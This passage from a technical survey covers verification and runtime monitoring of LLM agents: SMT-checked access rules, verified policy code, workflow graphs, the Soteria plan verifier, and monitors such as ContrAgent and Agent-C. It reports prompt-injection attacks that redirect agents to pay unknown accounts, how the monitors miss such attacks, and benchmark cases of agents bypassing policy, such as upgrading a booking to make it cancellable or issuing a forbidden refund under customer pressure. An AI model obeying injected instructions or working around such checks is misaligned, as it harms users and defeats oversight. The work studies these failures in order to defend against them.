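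Even if every assumption about the machinery is true, an agent can serve the family badly without breaking the contract. It can do nothing for 30 days, or it can choose a hotel rated 7 at 600 EUR over one rated 9 at 300 EUR because the more expensive hotel pays a commission. Both bookings satisfy the clauses against bad hotels and overspending. A prompt injection can also steer the agent into such choices, as long as the contract permits them. The contract protects people outside it only if the parties write in clauses that do so.

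The most expensive failure can happen without bad intent. The agent could spend 1,900 EUR on three nights in hotels before applying for the visa. If the consulate refuses, the Airlock terminates the contract as agreed and returns the 300 EUR, but nothing in the terms cancels the hotels. The family loses up to 1,900 EUR even though every clause held throughout. A clause that allowed only refundable bookings until the visa came through would prevent the loss, but one of the parties would have to think of it before signing.

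## Proofs about plans and rule sets before the agent runs

A check on each call can come too late. In the travel contract, the Airlock would let the agent spend the whole budget on two of the three nights. Examining the whole plan first could reveal the problem before the agent spent anything. Nobody can predict which call a language model will request next, so these proofs concern something already written down: a set of access rules, policy code, a graph of permitted steps or a plan. Each has a fixed meaning, and a program can examine every case it allows. The proof does not cover anything the agent does outside the rules, code, graph or plan examined.

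### Access rules

Most of these proofs rely on an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. The theories are rules for reasoning about things like numbers and text. To test a set of access rules, a developer uses the solver to search for a request that the rules allow but a requirement forbids. Any such request is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the requirement holds for every request the formula can describe.

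Suppose the shop from the refund example has three access rules for its refund tool:

- Allow any refund of at most $42.
- Allow a refund of at most $100 if the goods arrived damaged.
- Refuse a second refund on the same order, whatever the other rules permit.

The shop also requires approval for every refund above $42. A request gets past the rules and breaks this requirement if

(amount ≤ 42 ∨ (damaged ∧ amount ≤ 100)) ∧ ¬refunded_before ∧ amount > 42 ∧ ¬approved

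The solver has to make all four parts true at once. Because the amount must exceed 42, the first option in the brackets fails, so the goods must be damaged and the amount at most 100. The arithmetic part of the solver finds a number in that range, 43. The counterexample is an unapproved $43 refund for damaged goods. Each rule looks sensible alone, but the second one doesn't require approval.

Adding "approved" to the second rule repairs it. The only remaining way to satisfy the bracketed part of the formula requires approval, while the last part requires its absence. No values can satisfy both, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This result covers every amount without testing each one.

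Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a tool that uses a solver to check access rules in Amazon's cloud. The user writes the requirement as a second set of rules, and the solver checks whether the first set allows anything that the second does not. One of their examples lets everyone read all the files of a university course, except that students may not read the exam answers, so anyone who is not a student can read them. Such checks can be extremely hard in theory because the rules may contain wildcards, but Zelkova completed 99% of them in under 160 milliseconds.

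The solver often has to search over stored data as well. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that, in the access-rule language Cedar, a counterexample consists of a request and a set of records about users and resources. The solver may raise false alarms by constructing records that could never exist. In an example from *Cedar* (2024), it made team A a member of team B and team B a member of team A. Adding a general rule against such circles would make the problem undecidable, so the solver might never finish. Cedar's translator instead rules out circles only for the users and teams that the access rules mention. The language's designers proved on paper that the solver's results are then correct, both when it finds a counterexample and when it finds none.

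They also used the solver to compare old and rewritten rules for three applications, and each comparison took roughly 45 to 135 milliseconds. One rewrite replaced a rule covering a list of actions with a separate rule for each action. The two versions are equivalent until someone adds a new action that counts as a kind of "write". The original rule then covers the new action but the separate rules do not, so equivalence has to be proved again when the actions change.

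Counterexamples also help with writing rules. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write Cedar rules and sends it each counterexample until the rules pass. On 200 tasks with a reference solution, the final rules were equivalent to the reference in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. AutoCedar also splits the requirements into small pieces for a reviewer to approve, which may account for part of the gain. The solver checks the rules against these approved pieces, so any mistake in them carries over to the rules.

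Simple checks can find some faults without a solver. *NOMOS* (2026) compares the names in each rule with the published list of tools and their arguments. In rules for an airline agent, this check removed eight conditions that would have permanently blocked the tool because they read an argument it does not accept. A well-formed rule can still prevent an agent from completing ordinary tasks. In a group of test tasks called Slack, redirecting one rule to a different tool cut successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

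### Policy code

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, use a small Python function in place of access rules. It receives the details of a proposed action and returns "allow" or "deny". A language model writes the function from a request in plain language, and also writes preconditions and postconditions for it. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or settles them itself if no user is available, and then runs automatically generated tests. Finally, the program verifier Nagini tries to prove that the postconditions hold whenever the preconditions do. For the shop, a postcondition could be

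result = allow → (amount ≤ 42 ∨ approved)

If the proof or a test fails, the error goes back to the model for another attempt. The finished function then runs as a filter on the agent's actions.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks that plant instructions in an agent's input or tamper with its memory. Against undefended agents built on four language models, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded on average. None succeeded against VeriGuard, but none succeeded when a language model judged each action against the policy either, so this result is little evidence that the proofs help. Agents completed more tasks with the verified functions, averaging 57% to 85% across the four models, compared with 40% to 68% with the language-model judge.

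In an experiment that added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the generated function alone reduced successful attacks from 53.5% to about 10%, and further checks brought them to zero before formal verification was added. The proof therefore made no measurable difference to attacks on this benchmark, though it also covers inputs that the benchmark does not contain.

The response to a violation mattered more. Ending the task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan let it complete 62.1% of tasks, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Sending that message and also blocking the offending tool call stopped every attack, and the agent completed 63.3% of tasks.

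In two further tests, VeriGuard decided whether a user's request was permitted. It made no mistakes on questions about hospital records. On web tasks it caught 99% to 100% of forbidden actions, although 5% to 9% of its refusals were wrong.

At run time, a language model reads the agent's conversation and fills in the function's arguments. The proof covers only what happens after that step. If the model reads $420 as $42, the function correctly allows a refund of $42 and the customer receives $420. The constraints have a similar weakness, because a language model writes them too, and after the first round it can see the code when it does. The same misunderstanding can therefore enter both the function and the constraints, and the proof will still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues accept that a person must check the constraints.

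### Workflow graphs

An access rule or a policy function applies to one action at a time, but many requirements concern the order of several actions. *MANTRA* (2026) handles order by giving the solver a separate copy of the variables for each step, up to a fixed number of steps. If the agent calls a tool at step i, the tool's precondition must hold at step i, and its postcondition restricts what can be true at step i + 1. The method compares a formal model of a procedure with a separate list of checks, such as one requiring the agent to check inventory before it assigns a warehouse picker. If the two disagree, the solver returns a trace showing the conflict. The method misses any conflict that needs more steps than the limit.

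That limit disappears if the developer has fixed the possible steps in a graph. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a human review, and the edges are the permitted moves between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from programs written with four common agent frameworks. Its example is an email agent whose developer added a step for drafting replies to normal-priority messages but forgot to connect it to the sending step. The agent sends replies to urgent messages, but its replies to normal ones stay as drafts. A test with only urgent messages would miss the fault, but a search of the graph finds it immediately and prints the path to the dead end.

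Agentproof runs six checks on the structure of the graph:

- The run can reach every exit.
- Every step that the run can reach has a path to an exit.
- Only exits lack a next step.
- Every edge leaving a branching step carries the label "conditional".
- Every tool step names its tools.
- The graph contains a human review step.

The last check is weak because a review step anywhere in the graph satisfies it. A stricter version deletes all the review steps and searches again from the start. If the search still reaches the refund tool, the path it took is a way to issue a refund without review.

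Agentproof checks a rule about order by turning it into an automaton and searching all reachable pairs of a graph node and an automaton state. The number of pairs is finite (12 nodes and 2 states give at most 24), so the search ends even if the graph contains loops, and it covers runs of any length.

Xavier and colleagues tried this on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote themselves and seeded with typical mistakes. Five had structural defects and ten had no human review step. The results show that the tool finds known defects but, as Xavier and colleagues acknowledge, not how common those defects are in practice. Some of the ten workflows without a review step may not need one. In one workflow, the search found a missing review after an email draft, which ten random runs had missed. The structural checks were also fast, taking about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with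 5,000 nodes.

The rule language is a bigger problem. Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 rules and found that all of them fit the language, which they had also designed. One rule is meant to require approval for deploying software, but its formula, "deploy → F approve", requires the approval to come after the deployment. A workflow could deploy first, ask for approval afterwards and pass the check. The language has no direct way to write ¬deploy U approve, the form that worked for refunds, because it allows "not" only in "never" rules.

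The extracted graph can also be wrong. For one framework, Agentproof recognises a human review by the word "human" in the step's name, so it treats a review step called "manager_signoff" as a model call. The search also treats every branch as possible, including combinations that the program's conditions rule out, which produces false alarms but no missed violations if the graph is accurate.

### Plans that the agent writes itself

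A fixed graph suits an agent that does the same job every day. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that make a new plan for each request. The agent writes its plan in a small formal language, and a verifier checks the plan before the agent calls any tool.

The verifier uses two kinds of requirement. A tool contract gives the precondition and postcondition of one tool. A policy rule is a formula about the whole trace, in first-order logic, which has symbols for "every" (∀) and "some" (∃). An airline's rule that an agent must not cancel a reservation after the passenger has flown part of it becomes

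∀c: Cancel ( ∃d: No-Flown ( d before c ∧ d.reservation = c.reservation ∧ d.result = true ) )

Before every cancellation, the agent must have called the tool No-Flown, which checks that no flight has been flown. The call must concern the same reservation and return "true". Matching the reservations closes a gap in the refund formula, where approval for one order could be used for another. A second kind of rule restricts where a value can come from. For example, a refund amount must derive from a lookup of the reservation, so the agent cannot make it up.

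The plan itself is a guarded transition system. It consists of states and of transitions between them, each of which can perform an action such as a tool call. A guard is a condition that must be true before the run may take that transition. He and colleagues use this plan for cancelling a reservation, in an example where the airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking:

| State | Action | Next state |
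|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Fetch the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | Compute hrs, the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | None | DO_CANCEL if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancel the reservation | DONE |
| DONE | End with the task completed | |
| NOT_PERMITTED | End with the request refused | |

The software generates verification conditions from the plan and the requirements. These are formulas whose truth guarantees that the plan is correct. The software works through the states in order and, for each state s, builds a formula known(s) that describes every combination of values a run could have on reaching s. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition, and a transition adds its guard. For example, known(DO_CANCEL) includes hrs ≤ 24. If several transitions lead to the same state, the software joins their formulas with "or".

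The first condition covers preconditions. For each tool call in state s under guard g,

known(s) ∧ g → precondition of the call

The second condition ensures that the run cannot get stuck. Each state before the end must be reachable, so known(s) must have at least one solution, and at least one guard must always be true:

known(s) → (g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ)

The cancellation plan passes because hrs is always either at most 24 or more than 24. If the planner had written hrs < 24 and hrs > 24, a booking made exactly 24 hours earlier would match neither condition, and the solver would return hrs = 24 as the counterexample.

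The third condition covers the policy rules. For verification only, the software adds a step counter and a log for each tool that the rules mention. Each call to such a tool adds a log entry with the call's step number, arguments and result. At both end states, the flown-status rule requires that for each entry in the cancellation log, the No-Flown log contains an entry with a lower step number, the same reservation and the result "true".

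The plan has two paths. On the path to NOT_PERMITTED, the cancellation log is empty, so the statement is true. On the path to DONE, the cancellation log has one entry but the No-Flown log is empty, so no entry j exists and the statement is false. Dafny, a program verifier that passes such formulas to the solver Z3, reports an error at this point. Soteria rejects the plan and reports the failed rule to the planner.

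The planner can repair the plan by adding a call to No-Flown after the lookup, and a guard that sends a "false" result to NOT_PERMITTED. The guard is needed because the rule requires the result "true" and the tool might return "false".

Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier then relies only on the sub-plan's contract. Plans can also leave judgements, such as choosing suitable flights, to a language model. The verifier assumes that the model's answer will meet a stated condition, which the software tests at run time.

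Plan verification can also cover liveness properties, which a monitor can only report on. For example, one rule requires an agent to read back every file after writing it. Plans are not allowed to contain loops, so each has a finite number of paths, and the verifier can confirm that every path to a successful end includes the required read.

All these results assume that the tool contracts are accurate and that the rules express the airline's policy. A language model drafted both, and He and colleagues then checked the drafts by hand, clause by clause, and added what was missing. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 rules. They also corrected and added rules while auditing their experimental results.

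### How Soteria performed

The experiment used 207 tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, documents and command-line work. He and colleagues ran four language models on every task. They compared Soteria with an agent that had no safeguard and with three other safeguards: the rule-based monitor AgentSpec, Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts, and NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call.

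With Soteria, all four models had 100% conformance on all three benchmarks, while the highest figure for any alternative was 93.0%. The perfect score is largely due to Soteria's design, which also includes a runtime monitor that blocks calls that break the rules used for scoring. Safe success rates are therefore more informative than conformance.

| Model | Airline: best alternative / Soteria | Retail: best alternative / Soteria | Toolathlon: best alternative / Soteria |
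|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% / 60.0% | 20.2% / 35.1% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% / 62.0% | 38.6% / 45.6% | 2.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 70.0% | 31.6% / 56.1% | 4.7% / 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% / 88.0% | 46.5% / 90.4% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

Soteria's rate averaged 46.9% over the twelve combinations, compared with 27.5% for the best alternative. The gain came partly from avoiding violations and partly from finishing more tasks. In one retail task, Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards made 11 lookups, found everything it needed for an exchange and then passed the customer to a human. With a plan that specified the next step, it completed the exchange.

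The benchmarks' graders can miss violations. In one airline task, the unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it without checking whether the passenger had flown. It received full marks because the reservation ended up cancelled. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation until the agent checked the flown status. But the published eligibility rule alone would still allow an agent to upgrade a reservation in order to cancel it, because the rule accepts any earlier lookup that shows business class, including one made after the upgrade.

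The Toolathlon results are weaker than the ratio suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks without safeguards, counting runs with violations, and 18.6% with Soteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. The counts are also small, since 18.6% of 43 tasks is 8 tasks.

The main results come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini. To save money, they allowed three attempts to repair a plan instead of eight. Soteria's average safe success rate was 50.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46.3% to 55.3%. AgentSpec averaged 48.0% and its interval overlapped with Soteria's, so Soteria's advantage in completed tasks is uncertain for this model. Soteria's conformance was 100% in every run, compared with 91.2% for AgentSpec.

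Soteria writes a new plan after each customer message, which makes conversations expensive. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 to $0.34 for the alternatives. Planning added a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per message, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, where one plan serves the whole task, the same model cost $0.43 with Soteria and at least $0.90 without it.

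In the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed full verification within eight retries, and just under half passed on the first attempt. Without the library of sub-plans, only 38 of 60 passed. A failure does not prove that a plan is wrong, because Dafny may run out of time on a true statement. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the one that passed the most, warns the agent about the unverified rules and relies on its monitor.

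### When the agent departs from the plan

Soteria normally shows the plan to the agent as guidance, and the agent may choose a different call. He and colleagues measured the consequences by adding the parts of the system one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
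| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With verification and sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the runtime monitor as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone removed only three violations for each model. Plans that did not fully pass may explain a few of the rest, but GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations even though almost all of its plans passed with sub-plans. The proofs covered only the plans, and the agent did things outside them. Only the monitor, which checks the agent's actual calls, brought the count to zero.

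Workflow graphs and policy code have the same gap. Some frameworks let a program add steps or agents to its graph during a run. Xavier and colleagues note that their guarantees may then fail unless someone checks the new graph. A verified policy function protects only the actions that pass through it.

Soteria's strict mode closes the gap by permitting only the calls that the plan lists for the current state. It accepts only fully verified plans. It also blocks harmless departures from the plan. Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. If the plan has reached the cancellation step and does not mention the second reservation, strict mode blocks the lookup, even though no rule forbids it.

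## Runtime monitors and the experiments that tested them

In Soteria's airline tests, only the monitor on the agent's actual tool calls reduced violations to zero. A monitor has less information than a plan verifier because it can use only the events so far and the agent's next proposed action. Its check must also finish before the tool runs, usually in a fraction of a second.

### From a formula to a decision

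ContrAgent, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues built, first reduces each action to a set of true-or-false facts called interaction predicates. Some check a discrete condition, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or whether an argument matches a pattern. Others compare a number, such as the amount of a refund or the number of calls so far, with a limit. To work out which predicates are true, a step called grounding, ContrAgent uses pattern matching and counters but no language model, so the same trace always produces the same result.

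The facts then go to an automaton compiled from the contract. The stricter form of the refund rule is

(¬refund U approved) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

and its automaton needs only three states:

| State | Agent's next action | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Gets approval | Approved |
| Waiting | Issues a refund of any size | Broken |
| Waiting | Does anything else | Waiting |
| Approved | Issues a refund above $42 | Broken |
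| Approved | Does anything else | Approved |
| Broken | Does anything | Broken |

A session satisfies the rule if it ends in Approved. The version with weak "until" has the same states and moves, but a session that ends in Waiting also satisfies it.

The monitor blocks an action if it leads to a state, such as Broken, from which no path reaches an acceptable ending. It allows an action that leads to Waiting because approval may still come, even though a session that stopped there would fail the strict rule. Xiao and colleagues therefore separate "currently violated" from "permanently violated", and the monitor blocks only permanent violations.

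The rule that a confirmation must follow every refund, G(refund → F confirm), has two states, "nothing owed" and "confirmation owed". The agent can always get from the second back to the first, so this rule never produces a permanent violation during a session. Here are both rules in a session where the customer has asked for $50:

| Event | Refund rule | Confirmation rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
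| The agent looks up the order | Waiting: currently violated | Nothing owed: currently satisfied | Pass |
| The agent requests approval and the policy service grants it | Approved: currently satisfied | Nothing owed: currently satisfied | Pass |
| The agent proposes a $50 refund | Broken: permanently violated | Confirmation owed: currently violated | Block |
| The agent proposes a $42 refund | Approved: currently satisfied | Confirmation owed: currently violated | Pass |
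| The session ends without a confirmation | Approved: satisfied | Confirmation owed: violated for good | Report a failure |

After the block in the third row, ContrAgent removes the $50 proposal from its trace and returns both automata to their previous states. Otherwise a single rejected proposal would leave the contract broken for the rest of the session. The model receives a message that identifies the contract, explains the problem and, where possible, names the action to take instead. A contract can also redirect the call to a safer tool or refer it to a person.

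Some predicates concern a tool's result, so ContrAgent can evaluate them only after the tool has run. It evaluates them before passing the result to the agent, and it can withhold a result that permanently violates an assumption. This partly protects the shop from a policy service that an intruder controls, but only if some predicate distinguishes forged approvals from real ones. Withholding a result doesn't undo anything the tool has already done.

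ContrAgent keeps the formula and rewrites it after each action instead of building the whole automaton. Once approval has come, the "until" part is satisfied and only G(refund → amount ≤ 42) remains. A $50 refund then turns the formula into "false". Checks don't slow down as the session gets longer, and the median check took about 0.1 milliseconds with 38 to 65 contracts loaded.

Formula rewriting can detect a violation late. If one clause demands a confirmation and another forbids it, no session can satisfy both, but the formula doesn't simplify to "false" until the agent tries to confirm. ContrAgent looks for such conflicts in advance by testing whether its contracts can all be satisfied at once.

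### A live test on operating procedures

SOPBench is a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking, healthcare and hotels. Each domain has an operating procedure, and each task is labelled permitted or forbidden, depending on whether the procedure allows the customer's request. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks per domain, three times each, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action was not carried out.

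| Condition | Success | Safety | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | 1.96 s |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s more |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s more |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s more |

A monitor would improve safety less in most deployments than the rise from 32% to 98% suggests, because the agent in the first row had not been told the rules. Compared with an agent that had the procedure in its prompt, the agent with ContrAgent scored only 4 points higher on safety but 26 points higher on success. The prompted agent refused many requests that the procedure allowed, and did so more often as procedures got longer. On tasks with ten or more constraints, it completed 18% of the permitted requests, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them.

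The monitor's safety advantage was much larger with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Safety with the procedure in the prompt fell from 94% to 45%, but with ContrAgent it stayed at 98%. Success fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor can stop a weak agent from breaking rules but can't make it better at the task. Newer models may follow a long prompt more reliably, which would shrink the monitor's advantage.

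SOPBench also suits this kind of monitor unusually well because its procedures already exist as trees of conditions, and Xiao and colleagues compiled their contracts from those trees. A company whose rules are in a prose handbook would have to translate them first.

In a second test on SOPBench, Xiao and colleagues ran the same contracts over recorded runs of 23 models. The contracts caught only 75.1% of the 5,435 unsafe runs, and 55% of the 95 unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test. False alarms were rare, affecting fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models. Replacing the most influential predicate with perfect information raised the overall share caught to just 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the misses come from rules missing from the library, not from faulty grounding. The 98% in the live test is therefore a poor estimate of the share of violations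 that such a library would catch elsewhere.

### What recorded runs can show

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, hides an attacker's instructions in tool results such as emails and calendar entries. Xiao and colleagues used published AgentDojo runs of 22 models rather than running agents themselves, and checked the recorded calls in each run up to the first one that ContrAgent would have blocked.

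The contracts treat a value as untrusted if it appeared in a tool result but not in the user's message. They forbid any call with side effects whose target is untrusted and outside the set of legitimate targets for the task. If a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an order to send money to an unknown account, the monitor blocks the payment even if the model tries to make it.

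These contracts, written without knowledge of the attacks, cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across all models, with false alarms on 0.8% of ordinary tasks. A second set of contracts, mined from the recorded attacks, cut the share to 1.7%. But that set included the attackers' own addresses, and the researchers scored it on the same attacks, so the result is almost no evidence of how it would perform against a new attack. The 5.3% also depends on information that a deployed monitor would not have, because the legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solution for each task.

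With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the first set of contracts reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. With a different defence, which uses a language model to remove unneeded tools, 6.8% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed the same share of tasks. That defence added about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for ContrAgent.

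Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call. They only distracted the agent from its task or affected what it wrote to the user. In the rest, every argument of the harmful call was a legitimate value, so the monitor had no untrusted target to flag.

A replayed recording is informative only up to the first block, because the rest of it comes from an agent that was not blocked. Once a block occurs, Xiao and colleagues count the attack as stopped and the task as failed. Replay cannot show whether a live agent would recover and finish the task, or carry out the attacker's instruction by another route.

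Replay works better when the goal is only to establish what happened. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its alarms were correct. The records it missed were unsafe because of what their text meant, which checks on tool calls cannot detect.

τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, scores an agent by the final state of the database. An agent can therefore get full marks after breaking the company's procedure, for instance by changing a customer's data plan without first looking up how much data the customer uses. Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 procedural rules from the benchmark's policy documents and applied them to recorded runs. The table gives the share of tasks on which a model got the right outcome in all four attempts, followed by the share on which it also broke no rule in any of them. All three models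 date from the first half of 2025.

| Domain | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59.6% / 0% | 52.6% / 46.5% | 45.6% / 41.2% |
| Airline | 36.0% / 0% | 40.0% / 28.0% | 38.0% / 30.0% |
| Telecom | 25.4% / 0% | 19.3% / 12.3% | 26.3% / 12.3% |

Violation counts are hard to interpret without knowing which rules the agent broke. The zeros for Claude 3.7 come mostly from one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97% to 99% of its otherwise successful runs. Without that rule, its figures rise to 59%, 26% and 19%. The violations by o4-mini in telecom matter more, because in 46% of its successful runs there, it acted before checking the customer's data usage.

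### Event-triggered rules

ContrAgent's formulas take some training to write. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a simpler language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For the shop, the trigger could be a proposed refund, the check "amount above $42", and the response "stop". Other responses are to ask the user, run a different action, or have the language model reconsider. The checks are Python functions that can read the run so far, so a rule can also require an earlier approval. But such a rule specifies the order of events in Python code, which no general method can search for conflicts the way ContrAgent searches its formulas.

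Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The first, a coding agent, received 750 risky requests and tried to run a program in response to 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report a figure above 90%, which matches their data only if two categories are excluded because the agent's code turned out not to contain the risk. They inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run.

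The second agent controlled a simulated household robot. The rules stopped every hazardous task in the ten categories, and the agent still completed 54.3% of safe tasks, down from 58.6%. One rule, which forbids pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of suitable objects, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. The third agent drove a simulated car and obeyed the traffic laws in all eight scenarios. Checking the rules took a few milliseconds at most.

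Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules. For the robot, 96% of the alarms these rules raised were correct, but the rules caught only 71% of the dangerous cases. They also prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow, covering only the sensitive files named in the examples, and others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant.

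### A solver that checks calls during generation

Many rules depend on whether two values match. A retail policy may let an agent open an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if that customer owns the order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor that expresses such rules in first-order logic. Agent-C can also query the shop's database through read-only functions, since the trace may not show who owns an order.

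For each proposed call, an SMT solver tests whether

(trace so far, plus the call) ∧ specification

is satisfiable, that is, whether the session could still continue in some way that obeys every rule. This is the same test as asking whether an automaton can still reach an acceptable ending, but the solver can reason about order numbers, customers and amounts directly.

Agent-C makes this check while the model is generating its output. The solver runs once the model has written a tool name and its arguments. If the call fails the check, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool name and has the model generate another call. This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which commercial providers do not fully expose, so for their models Agent-C discards the call and prompts again. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, deleting and regenerating used 40% less output in the retail test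 than prompting again, and the agent's safe success rate was 42.1% instead of 36.5%. After a set number of failures, Agent-C stops retrying and records an error.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace obeys the specification and Agent-C allows another call, the longer trace also obeys it, meaning that a compliant continuation exists. They also prove that every session that ends with the status "safe" obeyed the specification. A session can end with the status "error" if the agent stops before taking a required action, so Agent-C has the same difficulty with liveness as ContrAgent. The proofs assume that no other process changes the database in the meantime.

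The experiments used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the user pushes for something that the policy forbids. In one of them, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card that paid for the order, and threatens to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted that refund although its prompt contained the rule. The commercial models both date from 2025. The table gives their results without Agent-C, except where it shows a change:

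| Model and domain | Conformance, ordinary tasks | Safe success, ordinary tasks (without → with Agent-C) | Conformance, adversarial tasks | Harmful goal reached, adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 47.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 70.6% | 3.9% |
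| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 78.4% | 2.0% |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100% and harm was zero in every row. Zero harm follows from full conformance, because Kamath and colleagues count a run as harmful only if it broke the policy. The design should produce full conformance, so the more useful finding is that blocking did not reduce the number of tasks these models completed.

An unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall conformance of 77.4%, with about 86% on ordinary tasks and 35% on adversarial ones. The adversarial figure is rough because it comes from only 34 tasks, each written around a known rule. The tasks also cannot detect harm that the specification permits.

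Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec on three Qwen3 models. With the largest, AgentSpec's conformance in the retail domain was 84.1%, and its safe success rate was 37.4%, compared with 53.3% for Agent-C. In the airline domain, AgentSpec had a slightly higher safe success rate than Agent-C, 38.7% to 35.8%, but its conformance was only 79.3%. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems, so some of AgentSpec's violations may be due to those rules rather than to AgentSpec's language. Agent-C was slower, averaging 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 without a guard.

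### Predicates that need a language model

A monitor can easily check a predicate such as "refund above $42", but it needs a language model or a trained classifier to decide whether "the agent greeted the customer warmly" is true. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) prove that their monitor is sound, meaning that a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" is always right. The theorem requires that the labeller, which decides which predicates are true, never marks a predicate wrongly or leaves out a relevant one.

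Alamdari and colleagues compared two ways of finding violations in logs from three simulated environments, which involved deliveries, cooking and science experiments. In one, a language model labelled single events and a temporal formula tracked their order. In the other, a language model judged the whole log. Small models using the first method found violations more accurately than much larger models using the second. Giving the whole-log judges correct labels for every step did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty was with the order of events.

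A test on artificial traces supports the same conclusion. The models had to say whether event B ever followed event A. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, and did little better than guessing at longer distances. The strongest models handled this pattern across gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy also fell with distance when the formula was more complex. The models had no tools. A newer model, or one that could write a short program to search the trace, might do much better.

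Labels can be wrong even when a predicate looks like a simple fact about a tool call. Some policies in the Agent-C experiments require the customer's explicit consent, which Kamath and colleagues represented by adding a tool that the agent calls to record it. If the agent calls this tool without asking the customer, the specification is satisfied even though the customer never consented. ContrAgent's predicates can instead check the customer's own message for a pattern such as "yes". The agent cannot fake that message, but the result may not reflect what the customer meant.

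### Checks on unfinished reasoning

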